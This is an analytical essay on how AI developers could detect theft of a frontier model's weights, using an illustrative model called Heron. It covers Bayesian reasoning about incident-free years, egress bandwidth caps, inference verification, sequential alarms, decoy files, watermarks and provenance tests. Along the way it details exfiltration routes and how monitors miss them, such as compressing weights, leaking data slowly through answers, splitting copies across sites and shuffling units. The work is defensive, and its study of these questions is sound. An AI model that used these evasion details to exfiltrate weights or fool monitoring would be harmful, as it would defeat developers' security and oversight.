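A year can be quiet in two ways. Either someone stole the weights and the alarm missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or nobody stole them, which has probability $1-p$. The chance of a theft given no alarm is the first of these as a share of both:

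$$P(\text{theft}\mid\text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 5% chance of theft in a given year, and alarms catch half of all thefts. Fifty developers lose their weights, and 25 of those get an alarm. Of the 975 that get no alarm, 25 (about 2.6%) have lost their weights without knowing it.

The table keeps $p$ at 5% and varies the alarms. All inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the real values, and the 5% is not an estimate of how often thefts happen.

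| Detection probability | Chance of theft after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

If alarms catch one theft in ten, a year without an alarm lowers the developer's estimated probability of theft only from 5% to 4.5%. If they catch nine in ten, it falls to about 0.5%. Whatever the starting odds of a theft, a quiet year multiplies them by $1-d$, where $d$ is the probability that the alarms catch a theft. "No known incidents" is therefore useful evidence to a reviewer only if the developer also gives a value for $d$ and some reason to believe it.

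False alarms change this only slightly. If 10% of theft-free years produce an alarm, fewer of the quiet years are theft-free, and the 2.6% in the middle of the table rises to 2.8%.

The public has weaker evidence than the developer, because a developer may detect a theft and not announce it. If the alarms catch half of all thefts and the company would disclose half of those, the public would hear about only a quarter of all thefts. The chance of theft given that none has been announced is then 3.8%, compared with 2.6% for the developer, which knows that no alarm went off.

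If the developer sets $p$ at 5% partly because it has never had an incident, and then lowers it because the year was quiet, it counts the same evidence twice. The starting figure has to come from something else, such as the number of people with access to the weights or what happened when hired testers attacked the storage.

### Silence clears the weaker attackers first

A single value of $d$ leaves out the most important part of the problem, which is that some attackers are much harder to catch than others. We can split the 5% into two groups, again with illustrative numbers. Ordinary criminals and clumsy insiders account for 80% of it, and the alarms catch them 90% of the time. Skilled spies account for the other 20%, and the alarms catch them 10% of the time.

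Among 10,000 imaginary developers, this gives:

| | Thefts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and clumsy insiders | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Skilled spies | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 370 | 130 |

That leaves 9,630 developers with no alarm during the year, of which 130, or about 1.35%, have had their weights stolen. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a theft by almost three quarters. But spies committed 90 of the 130 missed thefts, or about 69%, compared with only a fifth of all thefts.

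A year without an alarm lowers the chance of a theft by the weaker group from 4% to about 0.4%, but lowers the chance of a theft by the spies only from 1% to 0.93%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the group the developer was already good at catching.

The chance of a theft after a quiet year also depends on how the 5% is split between spies and other attackers, which nobody has measured. If half of it came from spies and the alarms were the same, that chance would be about 2.6%, and spies would account for 90% of it. A developer that argues only about the overall detection probability therefore omits the most important part of the argument, the mix of attackers.

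It is hard to say whether the change in the mix of likely thieves makes a theft more or less dangerous. An intelligence agency probably has the chips to run Heron at scale and the discipline to keep it hidden for years. It may also have less interest in a biological attack than a terrorist would, and more to lose if a copy got out. Either way, the risk differs from the one the developer started with, and a safety case that reports only a single overall figure hides that difference.

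Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers out of its security claims. A year without an alarm can be decent evidence that the attackers it does cover have not stolen the weights, but it probably adds very little evidence about the ones it excludes.

### Why prevention and detection fail together

Developers usually describe their security in layers. Access controls should stop a thief, and alarms should detect one who gets through. If access controls stop 90% of attempts and alarms detect 90%, only 1% of attempts end in undetected theft, provided that the two layers fail independently.

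This multiplication is valid only if the alarms work as well against attackers who get past the locks as against everyone else. They usually won't, because getting past the locks takes skill, and skilled attackers are also better at avoiding alarms.

The detection rate for all attempted thefts can be much higher than the rate for successful ones. Suppose amateurs make 900 attempts and experts make 100. Amateurs succeed 1% of the time and experts 50%. The alarms catch 95% of amateur attempts and 10% of expert attempts, whether or not they succeed. Across all attempts, the alarms catch 86.5%. But they catch only 23% of the 59 successful thefts, because experts commit 50 of them. A developer who applied the 86.5% figure to successful thefts in a safety case would expect to miss about 8, when the actual number would be about 45.

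The 23% is the figure to use for $d$ in the formula, because it concerns thefts that succeed. Statistics about blocked attacks mostly don't measure $d$, so a developer that stops thousands of amateurs a month may know very little about its chance of noticing an expert.

Often a single weakness both lets an intruder in and prevents detection, so the two failures have more in common than the attacker's skill. A stolen password is the simplest case, because it gives the thief access and makes the thief look like an employee or a supplier at work. This seems to have happened to Uber, a Fireworks customer. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud system that Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never fired. An unmonitored edge device can also let an intruder in and hide what the intruder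 does next.

Anthropic had a lapse with the same structure, though unrelated to theft, when one flag switched off both its biological-weapons filters and their logs.

Exercises by hired or official attackers are useful evidence because the attackers know about every intrusion they made, including any the defenders missed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported on two such exercises at organisations that run critical infrastructure. In both, its testers gained control of the whole network domain, the system that manages accounts and access. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

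Two organisations are far too few to estimate a rate, and neither was an AI developer. But the second could have shown a reviewer a clean incident record until the testers told it what they had done.

Alarms can still be useful after the locks fail. If someone who breaks into the weight storage can't reach the equipment that records traffic, the locks and alarms can fail separately, and multiplying their failure probabilities becomes more reasonable. But the developer has to show, rather than assume, that its own systems are set up this way.

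### Why renewing the case doesn't clear an old theft

Developers update their safety cases, and Heron's developer might review its own every year. Each review adds another year without a known incident, so the evidence appears to grow, even though it can become weaker evidence that no one already has a copy of the weights.

Most alarms are designed to detect copying as it happens. If a thief copied Heron's weights in the first year and left, those alarms would have nothing to detect in the second. A second year without alarms is therefore evidence about thefts in that year, but it doesn't change the probability that a theft in the first year was missed.

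Meanwhile, every new year brings another chance of a missed theft. If the years are independent and each has the same illustrative 5% chance of theft, the chance that at least one undetected theft has happened grows like this:

| Detection probability | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

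If a developer's alarms catch half of all thefts and it looks only at the latest year, it will report a 2.6% chance of undetected theft at every renewal of its safety case. But Claim 1, that people can use Heron only through the developer's interface, depends on the secure-weights premise. That premise fails if any unauthorised copy exists, including one stolen in an earlier year, and after five years the chance of that is 12.2%.

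Five years without an alarm are some evidence that thefts are rare, which the table leaves out by fixing the yearly chance of theft at 5%. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many thefts the alarms catch. Suppose the developer thinks the yearly chance of theft is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After five years without an alarm, the probability that it is 20% falls from 50% to 32% if the alarms catch 90% of thefts, but only to 48% if they catch 10%. A developer with poor alarms therefore learns almost nothing about the theft rate in those five years, while the chance that it has missed a theft keeps rising.

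Some thefts are discovered later. An intruder who stays in the network can still make a mistake that exposes them, and a thief can return to steal more, as Ding did. Suppose that a theft missed in the first year has a 20% chance of being discovered in each later year. Three more years without a discovery would then lower the chance that such a theft had occurred from 2.6% to about 1.3%. If the thief left for good and stays quiet, the yearly chance of discovery would be closer to zero, and the chance that a theft had occurred would stay at about 2.6%.

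Repeating the old argument therefore does little to show whether weights were stolen in earlier years, but new evidence about those years can help. Google discovered Ding's 2022 uploads at the end of December 2023, after it learned that he was running a rival company, which gave it a reason to search network records it had held for more than a year. A developer that renews its safety case without rechecking the old logs is relying on whatever its alarms caught the first time.

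## How well can a theft be detected while it is happening?

A developer has its best chance of catching a theft while the weights are still leaving its machines, and the size of the weights helps. A leading model's weights take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, as much as 300 million pages of plain text at about 3,000 bytes a page.

An egress limit uses this difference by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The developer sets the cap high enough for the model's answers but too low for a quick copy of the file. Suppose Heron's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the developer capped the connection at 10 gigabytes a day, the copy would take 100 days, even if the thief had full control of the machines behind the cap. The limit fails if the thief also controls the equipment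 that enforces it.

### From proposal to practice

Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), crediting much of it to other people. Greenblatt imagined a data centre with thick walls, one entrance and a few cables for outgoing data. Several independent devices would measure the traffic, and guards would search everyone who left. The cables would mostly carry finished answers, while customers' prompts and most of the model's working text would stay inside.

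The most ambitious hope was that a model might send out less data in its working life than its weights take up, which would make it impossible to steal the weights that way. Greenblatt imagined a future model writing a short book for each of the eight billion people on Earth. With optimistic compression, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, compared with 100 terabytes for the weights. Greenblatt gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to attack the building itself, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence.

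Limits on outbound data now seem to offer less protection than they once did. Rinberg (2026) roughly estimated in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A commenter on the post put both the weights and the daily text from a single data centre at between 1 and 10 terabytes. Since the limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need, on its own it would delay a thief by about a day.

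That figure assumes the thief takes over the whole connection, and another commenter pointed out that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. If the thief could use only a tenth of the traffic without customers complaining, the theft would take ten days instead of one. But the developer has to set the cap somewhat above average traffic to handle busy periods, which leaves some spare capacity for the thief to use.

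The developer can also compress the model's answers before they leave, unpack them on the other side and lower the cap on outgoing data accordingly. Rinberg estimated that this would lengthen a one-day theft to between 5 and 20 days, depending on the kind of text and whether the model may reword its answers. In a more extreme scheme, a small model outside the barrier asks the large one yes-or-no questions. This would lengthen the theft to about 250 days if it worked every time, but so far it often fails.

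Karvonen (2024) had earlier proposed, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, filtering the traffic as well as capping it, with a language model flagging outgoing text that looks improbable. If only one gigabyte a day could leave unfiltered, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to steal. This estimate assumes that the filter catches any stolen data in the rest of the traffic, but a skilled thief may be able to get past it.

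When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit how fast data can leave its network. They are one of more than 100 security measures. Its systems can also block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It didn't disclose the current limit, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to that goal.

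In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic called the egress controls experimental and said it might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection. It also reported that setting the limits had a side benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. A developer that doesn't know this can hardly tell a theft from an ordinary transfer.

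### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide thefts into three regimes by speed:

- **Fast:** the weights are gone before anyone can respond. A thief who controls 10,000 servers, for instance, could take a ten-thousandth of the file from each.
- **Intermediate:** the theft takes days or weeks, so staff have time to notice it and step in.
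- **Slow:** the theft takes months or years, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

An egress limit can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one, but only if it applies to the combined traffic from every place that holds the weights. If Heron runs in ten data centres with a separate cap on each, a thief who has broken into all ten can copy a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

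Other alarms then have to detect the theft or force the thief to go more slowly. The delay needed depends on $L$, the roughly two to ten months that freely downloadable models take to catch up with the stolen one. A year-long theft would probably give the thief a model no better than a free one, but a three-month theft could still leave the thief several months ahead.

### How long a remote theft would take

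Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple model of such a theft. Their thief has already broken into the servers that run a model similar to GPT-4, but can get data out only through the answers those servers send to accounts the thief controls. The theft takes $T$ days, where

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

The inputs for a service that sends only text are:

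| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Size of the weights | 28.8 trillion bits (3.6 terabytes) |
| $c$ | Share of that size left after compression | 1 for a full-size copy, 1/32 for a compressed one |
| $E$ | Data sent to each account per day | 240,000 bits, or ten pages of text |
| $N$ | Accounts the thief controls | 200,000, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users |
| $s$ | Share of that data the thief can use | 10% |

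The thief gets out $240{,}000 \times 200{,}000 \times 0.1$, or 4.8 billion, bits a day. At that rate, a full-size copy takes 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years, and a compressed copy takes 187.5 days, or about six months. The compressed figure matters because Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink a model's weights far more than standard practice suggests while keeping most of its ability.

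They then assume that the developer has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the theft each day. To finish undetected, the thief has to get through every one of the $T$ days, which has a probability of $(1-p)^T$. With their assumed $p$ of 0.1% a day:

| | Full-size copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Chance that the thief finishes undetected | 0.25% | 83% |
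| Detection probability over the whole theft | 99.75% | 17% |

The same alarm would almost certainly catch the theft of full-size weights but would probably miss the theft of compressed weights. A developer that cited only the full-size result in its safety case would be badly overconfident about detecting theft.

To catch 95% of the 188-day thefts, the developer needs $(1-p)^{187.5}$ to be 5%. This gives $p = 1-0.05^{1/187.5}$, or about 1.6% a day, sixteen times the assumed rate. The same calculation shows how much difference slowing the thief makes:

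| Length of the theft | Daily chance of detection needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% |
| 10 days | 26% |
| 20 days | 14% |
| 188 days | 1.6% |

If an egress limit prolongs a theft to only one day, the alarms have to be nearly perfect, but fairly poor alarms can catch a theft that takes six months, provided that they keep working and somebody reads them. In the model, a detection on the last day also counts as a success, so a developer that needs time to investigate should aim higher than these figures.

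### How far to trust the time model

All of these inputs are assumptions. Brown and colleagues call them order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody has measured the 0.1%. Their compression tests used models far smaller than GPT-4. They also describe the factor of 32 as extreme for their method, so a copy compressed that much might lose much of its ability.

The results also change a lot with the inputs. If the developer's identity checks limited the thief to 20,000 accounts, the compressed theft would take 1,875 days, and the thief would finish undetected only about 15% of the time. Checks that developers run to keep out banned users could therefore also slow a weight thief.

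Pictures and sound push the other way, because they take up much more data than text. Using the inputs that Brown and colleagues give for other kinds of service, the thefts would take this long:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
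| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One image a day per user is enough to remove most of the defender's advantage. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send finished pictures, speech and video to users. The machines holding the language model's weights would then send out only text, so the developer could keep the cap on their output low.

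The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that the daily chance of detection is fixed. This implies that a thief should always hurry, since fewer days mean fewer chances of being caught. But a thief who moves more data each day is presumably easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

If the daily chance of detection instead rises in proportion to the amount of data moved, a thief who goes twice as fast faces twice the daily risk for half as many days, so the total risk hardly changes. If the risk rises faster than that, the thief does better to go slowly, and the stolen model ages in the meantime. Developers should want alarms of this kind, such as one set just below a cap on data transfer, which doesn't respond to small flows but responds strongly to large ones.

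The daily chances may not be independent either. If the alarms miss a thief in the first week because nobody monitors the machine the thief is using, they will probably still miss the thief in the twentieth week. Multiplying the daily probabilities treats each day as a fresh chance, so the true probability of detection over six months could be well below the figure the formula gives.

### Checking the model's answers

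The $s$ in the formula is the share of outgoing traffic that a thief can use, and inference verification is meant to reduce it. The developer re-runs a sample of the model's answers on trusted machines to check that the serving machines generated them as they should have.

A language model's answers are less random than they look. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. A number called a seed fixes the random part of the choice, so the same model with the same seed and request should give almost exactly the same answer. If a server has slipped something else into an answer, that answer will differ from a rerun with the same seed.

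In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, Heron's developer would do the following:

1. A gateway between Heron's servers and the outside world records every request and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random, in a way that the thief can't predict.
3. The trusted machine runs its own copy of Heron over each request and its finished answer. It can check all the tokens in a single pass, which costs less than writing the answer again.
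4. For each token, it compares what the server sent with what the seed should have produced, and estimates whether ordinary computing noise could explain any difference.
5. Security staff look into large or repeated differences. They can slow down the accounts involved, isolate the servers or start a full investigation.

The fourth step needs an estimate because honest servers don't reproduce their answers perfectly. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are and how they group their work. Rinberg and colleagues sent one request to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. The model continued in only one way at about 95% of the points in its answers, and in two ways at most of the others. When they repeated the test with a small Llama model on their own machines, it continued in only one way at 99.8% of the points.

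The trusted machine can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers have been tampered with, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one tampered answer. If the share is 0.2%, the sample has to be about 2,300, which is still tiny for a service with millions of users. But one suspicious answer may not be enough to recognise a theft. To have a 99% chance of collecting 100 tampered answers at the 1% rate, the developer needs a sample of about 12,500.

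Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to carry stolen data, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit for any undetected thief, so a real thief would probably get less.

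The factor of 200 applies to a thief who could otherwise use all the traffic. In the time model by Brown and colleagues, the thief could use only 10% of it, so cutting the share to 0.5% would make the theft take about 20 times as long. The compressed theft would take about 3,750 days instead of 188. This estimate is rough because the two papers measure the share somewhat differently, but it would lengthen the theft from months to years.

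Rinberg and colleagues report the false-alarm rate inconsistently. Their abstract puts it below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, but their list of contributions gives $10^{-2}\%$, or 0.01%. In 500-token answers, a 1% rate would wrongly flag about five tokens per answer, while a 0.01% rate would wrongly flag about one token in every twenty answers. Their charts plot the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is perhaps more likely to be what they meant. At either rate, a large service would produce far too many flags for staff to investigate each one.

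The limit also holds only if the thief does not control the trusted machine, alter the records, influence the seeds or know which answers will be checked. Every outgoing message has to match a request, and the thief must have no other way to send signals, such as varying the timing of answers. Someone who has taken over the main servers may have gone further into the network, so the developer has to defend the checking system separately. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolated hardware, possibly with several checking machines run by different teams. A checking machine only has to report whether an answer passed, so its own egress limit can be very strict.

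### Combining weak signs into one alarm

A thief who steals the weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. If the developer lowers the alarm threshold to compensate, ordinary variation in the answers will eventually cause a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) instead adds up evidence across answers, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

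Their method works like a bet that the server is dishonest. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, and after each answer it multiplies the stake by

$$1+\lambda(A-q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't. The developer estimates $q$, the share of honest answers that contain such a difference, and deliberately errs on the high side. The bet size $\lambda$ depends only on earlier answers.

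Suppose $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an ordinary answer halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the stake does not grow on average. If a compromised server gives suspicious answers half the time, the stake usually passes 200 after about ten answers.

The alarm goes off when the stake, which starts at 1, reaches 200. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting there, no matter how long they play. This puts the chance of a false alarm at no more than 0.5%, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they set $q$ too low. In practice they run seven of these bets at once, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and average the stakes.

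They tested the method on four open-weight models against two kinds of attack. The weaker attacker can't see the seeds. The stronger attacker can, and uses them to make tampered answers look more like honest ones. For each setting they put together 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by resampling from a pool of test answers, and counted how many sequences raised an alarm:

| Model | Weaker attack: caught | Median answers to alarm | Stronger attack, slowest: caught | Stronger, medium: caught | Stronger, fastest: caught |
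|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No honest sequence set off the alarm. The monitor did very well against the weaker attack, since a thief would need far more than 14 answers to move a whole model. But it never caught the stronger attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B at any of the three speeds, although this is the model on which Rinberg and colleagues reported their 200-fold slowdown.

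The two results are compatible. The 200-fold figure is a limit on how fast an undetected thief can extract data, while the new test measures whether the monitor detects a particular thief. The attacks that the monitor missed were slow, which would help the developer if the thief wanted the full weights, but they would still be fast enough to leak something small, such as a password.

Against the medium-speed attack on Llama-3.2-3B, the monitor had caught nearly half the sequences after 250 answers and would presumably have caught more if it had watched for longer. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest answers contain so many differences that the attack barely stands out. Watching for longer may not help there unless the developer makes the servers more consistent or finds a better measure of suspicion.

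Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. It went off on 98% to 100% of the honest sequences and never on the weaker attack. The test is slightly unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left each developer to decide how to combine the flags, but it shows that per-token flags aren't usable as an alarm by themselves. The result for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, implies about one wrongly flagged token in 13,000, which is close to the lower of the two false-alarm rates that Rinberg and colleagues gave.

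The new method needs a calibration period during which the developer knows the server is clean. If an intruder is already tampering with answers, the monitor will treat the tampering as normal. A large change in what customers ask, or new hardware or software, can also invalidate the calibration. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each monitored stream, so a developer with separate monitors on 10,000 servers could get up to 100 false alarms.

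Both papers tested open-weight models much smaller than the largest frontier models, using requests from a public dataset. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both, but neither paper reports a detection rate on a frontier company's live service. Heron's developer would have to measure the rate on its own service, ideally by having testers stage thefts on its real servers.

### Decoy files

A developer can also set traps. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file with a tempting name, kept in private storage where no authorised user has a reason to open it. If someone loads the file, hidden code in it looks up a unique internet address, and the lookup alerts the security team.

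Decoys are cheap and need almost no maintenance. They also produce few false alarms if the developer places them well, because nobody should be using a decoy file. Traffic monitoring, by contrast, has to pick out a theft from millions of legitimate responses. A fake password can also serve as a decoy, raising an alarm when someone tries to log in with it. This could help against intruders who rely on stolen credentials, as the Fireworks attackers did. Anthropic lists decoys among its monitoring measures but gives no details.

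NVIDIA's version of the decoy file has two technical weaknesses. It needs the Pickle file format, which can run code when someone opens the file. Many developers prefer safer formats that can't run code, so a Pickle decoy may look out of place next to the real weights. The alarm also needs an internet connection, so it won't go off if the thief opens the copied file on an offline machine. An alarm that goes off when someone reads or copies the file inside the developer's own storage would avoid both problems.

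A decoy only catches someone who doesn't know which file is real. It therefore works best against an outsider searching the network, and adds no chance of detecting someone who goes straight to Heron. When a decoy is triggered, the intruder may still be looking for the real weights, which gives the developer a chance to act before the theft starts.

### Thefts that these alarms would miss

All three measures work best against a remote thief who has to search for the weights or send them out through the servers that answer customers. Other routes are harder to see:

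| Route | Egress limit | Inference verification | Decoy file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote thief using the model's servers | Slows the theft and may reveal it | May reveal it, unless the leak is slow | Works if the thief opens it |
| Insider with permission to use the weights | Works only if the copy crosses a capped connection | No | Unlikely, because the insider knows the real file |
| Someone carrying out a drive | No | No | Works only if they also take the decoy and open it online |
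| Development or backup machine | Works only if the cap covers that machine | No | Possibly |
| Staff or intruder at a hosting partner | Works only if the partner enforces a cap | No, if they copy the file directly | Possibly |

Theft by insiders with legitimate access is perhaps the hardest to detect, because opening the weights is part of their job. Anthropic requires an employee who wants access to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. This makes a theft harder and leaves a record. But if a thief gives a plausible reason, the approver has no grounds to object, and the record looks like normal work.

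Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines broadly as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees who are best placed to take the weights.

A thief who physically removes the weights avoids the network altogether. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their model, and so do Rinberg and colleagues. A few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a theft that would take six months through the model's answers could take an afternoon by hand. Greenblatt's searches at the door were meant to catch this, and Greenblatt considered it a large gain if thieves had to resort to physical attacks. Against physical theft, the developer depends on locks, cameras and searches, and the detection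 probabilities for the network don't measure how well these work.

Theft is harder to detect on development machines because staff have legitimate reasons to move weights there, such as saving partly trained versions, copying them between clusters and adapting them for new products. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of someone with valid credentials who transfers whole copies of the weights to outside storage. A cap on data leaving the servers that handle customer requests would not affect this, and a cap on development machines has to allow large, legitimate transfers.

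If a thief gets an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly monitored system, they need to steal only the decryption key from the main servers. Egress limits work because the weights are large, so they give almost no protection to a tiny key.

Someone can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, so the assumption that the weights were secure still held. Anthropic had not noticed the problem in those weeks but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, which suggests that detecting the misuse was much harder than stopping it.

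The last gap is at hosting partners, because developers often run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies, whose staff may have physical access to the machines. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company had committed to resist corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that it probably couldn't do so where those companies host its weights. It doesn't show that any such team has tried to steal them.

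A partner's employee could copy Heron from the partner's own storage without touching any system that Heron's developer monitors. The developer would then depend on the partner's alarms to detect the theft and on the partner to report it. A developer that states a detection probability for its own servers therefore needs a separate probability, supported by separate evidence, for every company that holds a copy.

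## How could a developer discover a theft after it is complete?

An egress limit no longer helps once a thief has the whole file. The developer may still discover the theft, but its options depend on what it can examine. Sometimes it can obtain a suspect weights file or only query a model that someone else is running, but often it can do neither.

### A suspect file

Suppose a file that looks like Heron appears on a download site, or the police find one on a seized server. If the thief hasn't changed the file, the developer only has to compare it with its own copies. But training the model to stop refusing requests changes its weights, so the developer would then need evidence that remains after such training.

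A forensic watermark is a hidden code that the developer writes into the weights before any theft. Brown and colleagues tested one that holds 128 bits, enough to record an exact time and the copy's data centre or server. They spread the code over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model and added spare bits to repair damage. They also shaped the changes so that later training would disturb them as little as possible. Writing the code took a tenth of a second on one chip. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits had flipped, and they recovered the code without error.

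This is a fairly gentle test. Brown and colleagues didn't try to remove the watermark. The thief they imagine also compresses the weights, then repairs a model of similar size with a billion tokens of training, over 800 times as much as they used to test the watermark. Compression replaces the weights with approximations, which might damage the code as well. So the watermark survives light retraining by someone who isn't trying to remove it, but it may not survive more.

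If the code does survive, it can show which copy was stolen and roughly when. Say Heron runs in ten data centres, and the developer writes a fresh code into each copy every week. A recovered code then identifies the site and the week. The theft can't have happened before the developer wrote that code, and if the developer deletes old copies promptly, it can't have happened much later. Separate codes for each hosting partner would show whose copy leaked. Mistral blamed its 2024 leak on a customer's employee, and a separate code for each customer could help support such a claim.

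A developer that never added a watermark can still test whether two model files share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the units inside a layer. This order is arbitrary, since shuffling the units consistently doesn't change how the model works. It comes from the random numbers that training starts with, so unit 500 in one model would resemble unit 500 in a separately trained model only by chance. In a model derived from Heron, unit 500 would usually resemble Heron's unit 500. The test matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the two orders agree.

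Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original. They also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model derived from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built another that realigns the units before comparing them. The new test still worked after they retrained entire layers from scratch. It lacks the earlier test's mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but its scores were as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

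Both tests treat a distilled model as unrelated because it starts from its own random initial weights. A match therefore means that somebody had the developer's weights and didn't just collect the model's answers. The tests also work on thefts from before anyone thought of watermarks, provided the developer kept its old weights. They don't show when or where the thief made the copy.

### Only the answers

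A thief could sell access to Heron under another name without showing anyone the weights. The developer can then query the service like any other customer and look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of answers that only Heron and models derived from it should give.

To help identify a stolen copy, the developer can plant a hidden mark in the model in advance. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) hides a 64-bit owner identifier in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. The model already gives the answer the identifier requires for about half of the questions, and a small edit to one layer changes the rest. An error-correcting code groups the answers into 24 blocks of eight, so the identifier can be recovered with up to eight blocks wrong.

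Hong and colleagues recovered the code every time from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including after further training, pruning, compression and merging with other models. The edit lowered average benchmark accuracy by at most two percentage points. The check for false alarms was limited to the unmarked originals of the same three models, and none of them produced one. Hong and colleagues want owners to register the code and the questions with a timestamping service beforehand. Otherwise an accused company could reply that the owner had chosen the code after seeing the answers.

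Other methods don't need any preparation. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a model confidently gets wrong in an unusual way. Two unrelated models often agree on the right answer, but they rarely make the same 40 unusual mistakes. In one example, a related model repeated 39 of the 40 wrong answers, and an unrelated one repeated 10.

Across 770 pairs of public models, this method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. It found 93.5% when Zhang and colleagues varied the instructions and settings around the suspect model. Older methods did far worse on the main test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reported finding over 80% of related pairs in its own experiments, with over 90% of its matches correct, but Zhang and colleagues found only 19% with its method at the same 1% false-alarm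 rate. Much of the gap came from the text they put around the questions. With plain prompts on both sides, the best older method reached 82%.

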